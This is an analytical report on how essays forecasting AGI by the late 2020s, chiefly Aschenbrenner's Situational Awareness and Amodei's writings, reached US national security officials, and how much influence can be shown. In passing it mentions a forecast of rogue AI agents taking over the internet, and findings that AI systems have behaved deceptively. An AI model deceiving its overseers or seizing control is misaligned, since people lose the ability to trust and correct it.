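# How essays and scenarios predicting AGI by the late 2020s reached national security officials

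## The texts, the officials and what counts as influence

Between June 2024 and November 2026, a small group of AI researchers and executives in the United States published long essays and scenarios predicting that AI would match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years. Most of them asked the American government to act before that happened. Journalists, and occasionally the writers themselves, have said that these texts reached national security officials and shaped their actions. It is fairly easy to show that an official read an essay, but much harder to show that the essay changed a decision.

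### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay series by a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses both terms in roughly these senses. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critical reply, describes Aschenbrenner's AGI as technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

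Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works on a task alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

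Aschenbrenner and Amodei both point to 2027, but they predict different levels of capability. Aschenbrenner expects AGI by then and superintelligence by the end of the decade, while Amodei expects something close to superintelligence around 2027. A staffer who writes "experts expect AGI by 2027" in a briefing merges these two claims.

The field uses "short timelines" for the view that AGI is likely within a few years, which here means by about 2030. A date in a title can mislead readers about how soon a forecaster expects AGI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of AI development in *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were somewhat later. The median falls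 later than the most likely year when a forecaster leaves enough room for AGI to arrive much later.

Much of the urgency comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the AI research themselves. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms bring a gain of about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Ten years at that rate would bring five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain, and he thinks hundreds of millions of automated researchers could achieve it in a year or less. Amodei was more guarded in 2024. He rejected the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because factories and laboratory experiments take time however intelligent the people or machines running them are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "recursive self-improvement", AI helping to build its own successors,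 had started across the industry.

For a government the consequence is strategic. If AI speeds up AI research, a country with a small lead might turn it into a large and lasting one. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, draws exactly this inference (he writes "could", and leaves open whether the lead would last), and he rests his case for chip export controls on it. These are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools, mainly to China. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. Amodei's account of three Nvidia chips shows how the line moved:

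- The H100 was off limits to Chinese buyers from its release.
- The H800 was legal under the 2022 rules and illegal from October 2023.
- The H20, weaker for training AI models but good for running them, was still legal in January 2025, and Amodei wanted it banned.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) disputes that the rules work. It uses the same event, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong and cheap model, to argue that a shortage of chips may be pushing Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently.

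### The main texts and what they ask for

Three more essays by Amodei complete the list. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state and learning that a country of 50 million geniuses has appeared around 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings. *Policy on the AI Exponential* moves from warnings to draft regulation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law. For the January 2026 essay, the table takes the forecast from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and the requests from Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. The China part of the September 2026 entry comes from The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI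 development*.

| Date | Author and text | Forecast | Main request to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible"; superintelligence by the end of the decade | Protect AI companies' secrets from China and keep the lead; predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI as early as 2026, possibly much later | Lead a coalition of democracies that blocks or delays rivals' access to chips |
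| January 2025 | Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 | Enforce chip controls well and close loopholes |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy* | Superintelligence, which AI researchers now anticipate | Deter rival bids for AI dominance by threat of sabotage; keep dangerous AI from rogue actors; compete |
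| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later | None; the authors call it "not a recommendation" |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, if progress continues | Chip controls, transparency rules, safety research |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI likely if current trends hold for a year or two more | Mandatory outside testing; power to block the release of dangerous models |
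| September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Within 6–12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet | Require outside evaluators inside AI companies; help companies agree on a slower pace; seek coordination with authoritarian states while keeping chip controls |
| November 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | AI already overtaking people in one domain after another | A law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving AI |

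Two entries in the last column need careful reading. Kokotajlo and colleagues make no recommendations, so officials who act on their scenario have drawn their own policy conclusions. Aschenbrenner presents the government project as a prediction, but he adds that no startup can handle superintelligence, so an official could reasonably read it as advice.

Over two years, the aim of Amodei's requests changed from winning a lead to slowing the whole field. He asked for chip controls throughout.

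### Who could act on them

The offices these authors hope to reach have very different powers, and an essay that persuades the wrong one may change nothing.

The national security adviser and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) work for the president. They coordinate the departments, draft presidential orders and memoranda, and decide which disputes go to the president. They can put chip controls or a dialogue with China on the agenda, but they cannot issue regulations.

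The Bureau of Industry and Security, a small part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for the chip rules. Congress has exempted its export rules from the usual requirement to take public comment first, so the bureau can act quickly once the White House agrees. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review export licence applications alongside it and can take disagreements as far as the president. Tighter chip controls need approval from fewer people than any other request in the table.

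The Pentagon has a say in those licences and has its own budget. It buys AI systems and decides how the armed forces use them, and it would be an obvious place to run a government AGI project. Intelligence agencies do not make policy, but they assess how far China has got and who is trying to steal from American companies, and their assessments influence what other officials think is possible. An analyst who comes to believe in short timelines could therefore have a great deal of influence on policy.

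Amodei's proposal to let the government block a model's release would almost certainly need a statute, and a crash programme on the scale that Aschenbrenner foresees would need money that only Congress can appropriate. Committees and their staff do most of the work in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees handle export control law, and the two Armed Services committees write the annual defence bill, to which members attach many other provisions. The House select committee on competition with China can hold hearings and publish reports but cannot send a bill to the floor. Staff write most of the questions that members ask at hearings, so a young aide is more likely than the member to read a 165-page essay.

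Advisory commissions can only recommend, but they can give ideas and people standing. Congress set up the best known one in this field, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in 2000, and it reports every year. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, chaired an earlier national commission on AI. An official who shares his views may have picked them up from him in a meeting years before the paper came out.

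### Five levels of evidence

A claim that a text influenced Washington can mean that people emailed it around, that a rule would not exist without it, or anything in between. This report uses five grades of proof to distinguish these claims. To illustrate the grades, suppose someone publishes an essay called "The Narrow Window", which urges the government to require export licences for datacentre cooling equipment. The essay, the officials and the events below are invented.

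1. Circulation: the text moved among officials. A reporter writes that "half the Pentagon" has a copy of "The Narrow Window", and names nobody.
2. Confirmed reading: a particular official is on record as having read it. A former NSC director tells a podcast host that she read the essay on a flight to Brussels and disagreed with most of it.
3. Citation: an official names the text in a speech, a hearing or a document. A senator waves a printed copy at a witness and reads out a line.
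4. Borrowed ideas or wording: an official document repeats something distinctive from the text, with or without credit. A Commerce Department memo warns of an "eighteen-month cushion", a phrase that the essay coined.
5. Changed decision: an official did something that he or she would otherwise not have done. A draft rule of 1 March leaves out cooling equipment. On 3 March the head of the bureau sends the essay to the drafters with an instruction to add the equipment for the reasons it gives, and the final rule contains it.

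Evidence at one level does not establish the next, because at each step a more ordinary explanation fits the same facts. People forward long documents that they have not opened. The NSC director read the essay and was unmoved. The senator may have wanted licences for years and cited the essay to support that view. He may not even have read it, since an aide could have marked the line, so citation does not prove reading, even though reading is lower on the list. The memo's author and the essay's author may both have heard the phrase from the same engineer. Only the fifth example shows what changed and includes a stated reason, and even there the drafters may have planned to add the equipment anyway. Political scientists call the systematic version of these checks "process tracing".

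The fourth level is especially easy to misjudge with these texts because so little in them was original. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, quotes an AI governance expert who said that Aschenbrenner "took what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Officials talk to those companies directly, so a government paper that resembles *Situational Awareness* may simply draw on the same source. Chip controls raise a similar problem at the fifth level. They began in October 2022, twenty months before the earliest text in the table, so an official who tightened them later was continuing a policy that already had its own reasons.

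Goldman's article is also typical of the public evidence. She writes that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essay like a prized intelligence assessment, but she names none of them. She does name Ivanka Trump, who praised it on social media but held no office. She also quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI and felt on reading the essay that "some general or national security person" would read it and demand action. Aaronson's prediction may well have been right, but it doesn't identify any such reader.

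### Why the record is thin

Goldman compares the essay's ambition to that of the "Long Telegram", the 1946 cable in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. The comparison also shows, though she does not discuss it, why the essay's readers are harder to trace. Kennan sent his cable through official channels, so historians can work out a good deal about who received it, whereas a free website has no distribution list and nobody records what aides read informally. Any notes officials make about the essay are also mostly unavailable. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress or, as a federal appeals court ruled in 1996, the NSC, and the agencies it does cover may withhold their internal deliberations.

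The authors gain from a reputation for influence. When Aschenbrenner published his essays, he also launched a hedge fund based on their forecast, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman. Investors have an obvious reason to like a manager whom policymakers consult. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they lacked chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he credits Anthropic with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In his November 2026 essay he recalls his proposal for embedded evaluators and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, "advocated similar steps". He does not claim that his proposal led to those steps. Readers will tend to infer that it did, but the similarity is evidence of the fourth level at most.

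Officials have an interest in quoting texts that support their positions, and they may do so long after making up their minds. An official who wants tighter controls benefits from quoting an American executive who builds the technology, while one who wants looser controls can quote Brookings, which wrote about the same Chinese model in the same month. Conversely, an official whom an essay did persuade may prefer to credit an intelligence assessment, particularly if the essay's author sells AI, and the public record would then contain no citation of the essay.

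## Situational Awareness and its readers in Washington

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner said he had only asked three outside researchers for comments on a safety document. He thought he was really fired for an earlier memo, in which he called the company's defences against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that it fired him over his security concerns. Two months after the firing, he published *Situational Awareness*, in which he expanded the memo's complaint into one of the main chapters.

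*Situational Awareness* argues that more computing power and better algorithms will produce AGI by about 2027, that AGI will take over AI research and produce superintelligence, that superintelligence will decide wars, and that the government will therefore take charge of it. A reader who rejects an early step has little reason to accept the later ones. The essay's complaint about security is an exception, because a company can have secrets worth stealing even if AGI is decades away.

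### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, which he shortens to "OOMs". He estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown by about half an OOM a year for fifteen years. Algorithms have improved at a similar pace, so each year a developer needs only about a third as much computing power for the same result. His best evidence for the pace of algorithmic improvement comes from results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, between 2012 and 2021. For language models he relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which he concedes are less certain because the leading companies no longer publish the figures.

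He combines the two into "effective compute", which treats a better algorithm as if it were a bigger computer. Over four years, his rates give:

10^(0.5 × 4) × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 10^2 × 10^2 = 10,000

His headline figure is 100,000, ten times as much.

| Source of growth | Rate per year | Four years at that rate | His estimate for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5 OOMs | 2 OOMs (100x) | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
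| Algorithms | 0.5 OOMs | 2 OOMs (100x) | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Both together | 1 OOM | 4 OOMs (10,000x) | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 (100,000x) |

The extra factor of ten comes from computing power. A hundredfold increase in computing power would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, which Aschenbrenner thinks very likely by the end of 2027. A thousandfold increase would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls only plausible, but his best guess assumes it. "Four years" is a loose description, because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after OpenAI released GPT-4, his starting point, in March 2023. Over that whole period, his yearly rates give a factor of around 60,000.

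The size of the increase matters because *Situational Awareness* predicts a repeat of the jump from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. It estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two models, or by a factor of about 30,000 to a million. Another 100,000x increase would be a comparable jump, but 10,000x would fall short.

Aschenbrenner cannot calculate how much ability extra computing power will produce, so he reasons by analogy. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could barely count to five, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of that size to take the models past people with doctorates. He admits that the extrapolation is rough and qualitative, and trusts it mainly because sceptics have repeatedly been wrong. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5%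 of them, and professional forecasters expected slow progress. A year later the figure was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. These results are good evidence that forecasters underrated progress on exams, but weaker evidence about jobs, since many people who are good at exams need months to become useful at work.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this problem is "unhobbling", his term for removing the limits that stop a model from using the ability it already has. For example, a model does badly on a hard maths problem if it must answer immediately, but much better if it can work through the steps first. He says this change alone can improve results on mathematical problems more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. On a set of longer tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form, 20% at release after further training, and nearly 40% with later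 training and better tools.

The forecast also depends on unhobbling, which he leaves out of the sum above because he cannot put it on the same scale. To become what he calls a "drop-in remote worker", a chatbot needs to learn the background to a job as a new employee would, use a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. He estimates that in mid-2024 a model could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). He equates that to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to several months.

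Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether a system could fully do his job or his friends' jobs as AI researchers and engineers. It doesn't require physical tasks such as fixing a sink. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" by this test, though elsewhere he writes more flatly that "we are on course" for it. He also says the error bars are large. Developers had already used much of the text on the internet, and he thought progress might stall if they found no substitute for it.

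Aschenbrenner thinks that AGI will probably arrive this decade, but that if it doesn't, it may be a long way off. Much of the growth in computing power comes from spending, which cannot keep rising by half an order of magnitude a year once a single cluster costs a trillion dollars. A government reader who took only the date from the essay would be unprepared for a long delay.

### A hundred million researchers

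The intelligence explosion depends on how many automated researchers a company could run, which Aschenbrenner estimates in a footnote. He assumes tens of millions of chips in 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought some 33,000 tokens from one of OpenAI's best models, so the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that is the output of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves about 100 million automated researchers working around the clock.

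Aschenbrenner claims that a roughly millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. He makes such a large allowance because researchers need chips to run experiments. His friend James Bradbury, whom he credits with the best version of this objection, points out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models. This is probably because they lack chips, and automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the humans they replaced. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other things, that they cannot see what the companies know, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments on bugs. His reply shows that academics are a poor comparison, but the tenfold figure is still his guess.

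*Situational Awareness* also allows for a slower scenario, in which AI makes research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026–2027, three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast in 2028–2029. Superintelligence still arrives by the end of the decade.

### Military power and stolen secrets

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, a lead he puts at twenty to thirty years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. In his view, such a lead would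 probably even let a country find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them.

All of this depends on the intelligence explosion. If AI speeds up military research only modestly, a two-year lead in AI is worth about as much as a two-year lead in radar or submarines, which is useful but seldom decisive.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety reasons. He argues that a two-year lead would let a country stop for six months to check that its systems are under control, which a two-month lead would not allow. He calls an early treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by cheating. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

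Situational Awareness does not assume that America will win the race to AGI. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips Chinese factories could already make were only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. In the previous decade, China had also added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American companies still had better algorithms, but he thought China could easily steal them.

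AI companies have to protect both their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that make up a finished AI system, stored in a file that a thief can copy. The algorithmic secrets are the methods for building the next model, and someone who knows them could pass on the important parts in an hour's conversation. Aschenbrenner worried more about the secrets in the short run, and predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He quotes Google DeepMind's own assessment that its protection of its weights was at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. He also estimates that chip controls perhaps triple what computing power costs a Chinese company, while lax security gives away algorithms worth about as much.

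An official could act on this chapter without believing in AGI by 2027. The government already vets people who handle secrets and guards buildings against foreign spies, and Aschenbrenner asks it to help AI companies do the same.

### The Project

The last step is the government takeover, which he calls "The Project" and expects around 2027 or 2028. He bases this on two historical episodes. American politicians ignored Covid in early 2020, then abruptly changed course, and Congress spent more than a tenth of national income in a few weeks. In the late 1930s most physicists thought an atomic bomb was a remote prospect, but they changed their minds and the government built one. He predicts that a few more shocking advances in AI, and perhaps a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in a laboratory, will lead to a similar consensus. He then expects the leading companies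 to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and power stations.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development, but he also argues at length that it must, because only the government can stop foreign spies, provide a proper chain of command and manage the dangers. Five months after he published, a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, though the resemblance alone does not show whether its members took the idea from him.

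### The evidence of readership

On 23 June 2024, less than three weeks after the essay appeared, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reduced it to a numbered list of predictions, including the leak to China and superintelligence as the United States' most important defence project. Axios has many readers among congressional aides and officials, so an aide who talked about Aschenbrenner that summer may have read only the list and not the 165-page essay.

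The best-known reader is Ivanka Trump, who shared the essay on social media in September 2024. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply arguing that America would do better to cooperate with China, opens with her post and says that the essay had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". She had been an adviser in her father's first White House, and her post shows that the argument had reached his family while he was still a candidate, four months before he became president again. Goldman does not report that Ivanka Trump passed the essay on to him or to anyone who later worked for him.

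Goldman gives no source for her statement that officials circulated the essay. She says she spoke with more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders, but does not list any officials. She granted some of them anonymity, so one may have worked in government, though nothing in the article suggests it. People in the AI industry may well know what officials are reading, since they meet them often, but they are also the people most likely to overestimate how closely Washington follows their friends' writing.

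She also reports that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers. If so, these discussions may matter more than the essay's circulation, because in a meeting he can answer objections and learn what his listener is able to do. Their influence would also be harder to trace, since an official he persuaded in person might never read the essay.

When Scott Aaronson told Goldman that some general would act on the essay, he was recalling a reaction from the year before. By the time he spoke to her, he had more specific fears. He said the essay's message had reached Washington just as people who want faster AI development were gaining power, and he worried that they would use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. These people included David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, both then working in the White House. This is the closest Goldman's article comes to connecting named officials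 with the essay, and Aaronson does not claim that either man had read it.

Goldman's evidence shows only that the essay circulated in government, which is the lowest of the five levels of influence. Her article does not quote any official who mentions the essay in a speech, an interview or a document.

### Why it travelled

Situational Awareness found readers in Washington, although few people outside the AI field read the many long essays about AI and catastrophe that appear every year. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had a gift for judging the mood of powerful people, who already wanted to hear that America must beat China and take AI security seriously. "Even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect," this person said. The US government was already restricting China's access to chips, and Aschenbrenner praised the restrictions and told the officials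 responsible that they needed to do more. He was also somewhat newsworthy because his former team at OpenAI, which worked on ways to control superintelligent AI, dissolved within weeks of his dismissal after both its leaders left.

Aschenbrenner made the essay easy to use. Each chapter stands on its own, as he points out on the page announcing the series, and the table of contents briefly summarizes each one in plain, confident sentences that a staffer can copy into a memo. He also invites readers to see themselves as part of the small group that he says understands what is coming, perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco. The note at the front of the essay is more modest, and lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

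Situational Awareness relies heavily on Cold War history to persuade. Aschenbrenner opens the chapter on security with physicists arguing in 1939 about whether to keep fission research secret. He compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive power a thousandfold within seven years. These comparisons make AI look like a familiar problem to people who have spent their careers on deterrence and arms control. They also embarrass sceptics by likening them to the eminent scientists who thought it prudent to play down the bomb. The analogy is less useful for understanding a technology that private companies sell to hundreds of millions of customers.

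Goldman's comparison with Kennan's Long Telegram is her own, since she does not quote Aschenbrenner making it and he declined to speak to her. It is reasonable as a description of ambition, because Aschenbrenner and Kennan both wanted to alert an American elite to a danger from a rival power. Both also wrote at length.

Aschenbrenner held no government post, and no one in government had asked for his views. Kennan, by contrast, was a diplomat in Moscow answering a question from his own government. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, made sure that other senior officials saw his reply, and within about fifteen months Kennan was running the State Department's new planning staff.

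Kennan was cautious about what the telegram had achieved. He wrote in his memoirs that six months earlier it would have met with disapproval, and that six months later it would have seemed redundant. By his account, it worked because its readers were already changing their minds. *Situational Awareness* may have worked for a similar reason. Kennan also spent much of his later life complaining that others had turned his idea of containing the Soviet Union into a mainly military policy, and Aaronson fears something close to this for Aschenbrenner.

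"Situational Awareness" remains a reference point. The Free Press opened an article on who should control dangerous AI with the essay's warning about the national security forces that the technology would unleash.

### The fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund without waiting for the government. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* presents the fund as his response to losing his job. Well-known technology investors, including Nat Friedman and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, provided the money to start it. According to Goldman, the fund buys shares in companies that should gain from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and bets against industries that might fall behind. It returned 47% after fees in the first half of 2025.

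Some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues object to this more strongly than to anything in the essay. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people who accept his arguments still disapprove of his raising money on excitement about AGI, "even if the hype is justified", and of his stirring up a race with China. Another said that since Aschenbrenner had worked on preventing an AI catastrophe and was now funding AI development, either he no longer took the danger seriously or he was being disingenuous.

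Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls the fund a "theory of change". On this view, Aschenbrenner is earning credibility in finance by betting on his own forecast, and that credibility will give him more say over how AI develops. The fund's spokesperson says Aschenbrenner has put almost all of his net worth into it.

The defence is a good answer to the charge that he does not believe what he writes, but it does much less to address the conflict of interest, since a sincere investor also profits when other people come to agree with him. His shares rise if investors expect AGI, whether or not it comes, and they would rise further if Congress spent trillions on chips and power stations, as he predicts it will. He said openly in a podcast interview at the launch that an investor could perhaps make a hundred times his money if markets priced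 in AGI tomorrow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's work as a fund manager does not make the forecast in "Situational Awareness" wrong, and anyone can check the growth rates he chose without trusting him. An official who invited him to give advice would have more reason to worry, because in a private meeting it is harder to separate his analysis from his interests as a fund manager.

### The forecast in late 2026

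Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by the end of 2027 and the government project by 2028. Neither deadline has passed, but some of the intermediate steps can already be checked.

Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have done well. Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the kind of "unhobbling" he had described. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which reviews the predictions he attached dates to, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. In September 2026, Amodei claimed that AI systems across the industry had begun helping to build their successors. If he is right, this is an early stage of the feedback Aschenbrenner expected, but it falls well short of Aschenbrenner's own test. No leading company says it can do without its human researchers, and his forecast leaves little more than a year for that to change.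 AGI by 2027 looks less eccentric than it did in 2024, but a good deal would still have to go right.

Situational Awareness predicted that AI companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is nearly impossible to score because successful spies don't reveal their thefts. Strong Chinese models are weak evidence either way, since Chinese engineers might have stolen the methods or worked them out themselves.

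Aschenbrenner's predictions about the government were his least accurate. He assumed that fear of China would lead Washington to guard AI as a military secret. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points instead to commercial deals and looser export controls, which make American technology easier for other countries to get. The leading companies have not merged and remain in private hands. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves them in charge of what they build.

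He may yet be right about the timing, but his prediction is hard to test before 2028 because he expects the government to do nothing for a long time and then act all at once. According to the same review, the prediction also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, which has come to look less plausible. Researchers have since found AI systems behaving deceptively. If a government cannot rely on such a system to follow orders, taking it from a private company does not solve the problem, and the military advantage meant to justify the takeover is also doubtful.

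## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. The summary volume, USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), lists ten key recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The second is to end the duty exemption for cheap parcels that Americans order online.

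Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months before the commission recommended one. The recommendation cites no source, so any evidence that his prediction influenced it has to come from what the commission asked for and how its members explained it.

### What the commission asked for

Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and would fund them. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". This rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The Pentagon reserves it for a few of its most urgent programmes. A factory that makes transformers, for example, would have to fill a DX order before one from an ordinary power company.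 For a company facing a long wait for electrical equipment, the rating could be worth more than the funding.

The commission set no budget or deadline and named no agency to run the programme. It also did not explain how to keep an AGI under control. Its recommendation on export controls was much more detailed. There, the commission asked the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees within 30 days of licensing a sale to a blacklisted company, and proposed a task force with its own budget that would report to the national security adviser.

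The recommendation's goal is unclear. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI and the second superintelligence, so a system that only matched human experts at everything would meet just the first part of the definition. More than a year later, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on Chinese industry, still referred readers to the 2024 definition.

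The proposal also differs considerably from Aschenbrenner's. His version merged the leading companies under government control, partly to protect their secrets. The commission would leave the companies separate, and its AGI recommendation does not mention protecting secrets. If the commissioners borrowed from his essay, they took the historical comparison and the urgency but left out his most distinctive ideas.

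### Who was asking

Congress created the commission to report on what trade with China means for national security. Party leaders in both chambers choose its twelve members. The letter accompanying the report describes the 32 recommendations as "for congressional consideration", and committees are free to ignore them.

All twelve members voted for the report, which gave the AGI proposal more authority than any essay had. A congressional aide could present it as the unanimous advice of a bipartisan commission instead of citing Aschenbrenner. But the vote covered the whole report, so it doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI.

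### The evidence on China

The recommendation is part of the USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which also covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries. Its section on AI compares the two countries in some detail and puts the United States ahead on most measures.

| Area | What the commission reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese companies about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips |
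| Cloud computing | Three American companies with 67% of the world market, China's three largest with roughly 8% |
| AI models | Chinese companies at least a year behind, according to industry insiders, or at least two, according to Alibaba's chairman |
| Elite AI researchers (the top 2%) | 57% working in the United States and 12% in China in 2022, against 65% and less than 3% in 2019 |
| Data | Advantages on both sides |

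The figures for researchers show China gaining quickly, and the chapter gives other evidence of Chinese ambition. In 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Chinese military was buying AI for drones, surveillance and logistics. Some analysts thought that by June 2024 two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on certain measures. This evidence supports the claim that China wants to be strong in AI, which few people dispute.

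The report does not show that China was racing to AGI, though Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was. Critics who searched the full report of nearly 800 pages found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommend the programme. The chapter's pages on AI never use the term. The recommendation also does not follow from the rest of the chapter, whose closing discussion of AI covers chips, open models and Chinese access to foreign datacentres.

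Critics also found technical mistakes in the USCC report. It refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also states that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. These errors suggest that no specialist checked the AI pages, but they have little bearing on the recommendation, since a commissioner could confuse two product names and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The missing evidence about China is a more serious problem, because the whole case for racing depends on the possibility that China might win.

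The commission may have known more than it published. Its members received classified briefings, and according to the accompanying letter, some findings from such briefings go into a classified annex. Public evidence was also available. DeepSeek had openly described AGI as its goal before the report came out, although one company's ambition is much less than a national programme. *Two Loops*, the 2026 working paper, describes a different Chinese strength, which is that free models running on modest hardware help Chinese factories to use AI and collect data from it. USCC warns that this advantage may survive even successful chip controls. An American crash programme to reach AGI first would do little to counter that advantage.

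The commission was interested in an AI contest with China before *Situational Awareness* appeared. The chapter draws on a hearing held on 1 February 2024, four months before the essay, and the transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists an opening statement by Helberg. However, the report was current to 11 October 2024, so the commissioners could have read the essay in the four months after it appeared.

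### Kuiken and Schriver explain

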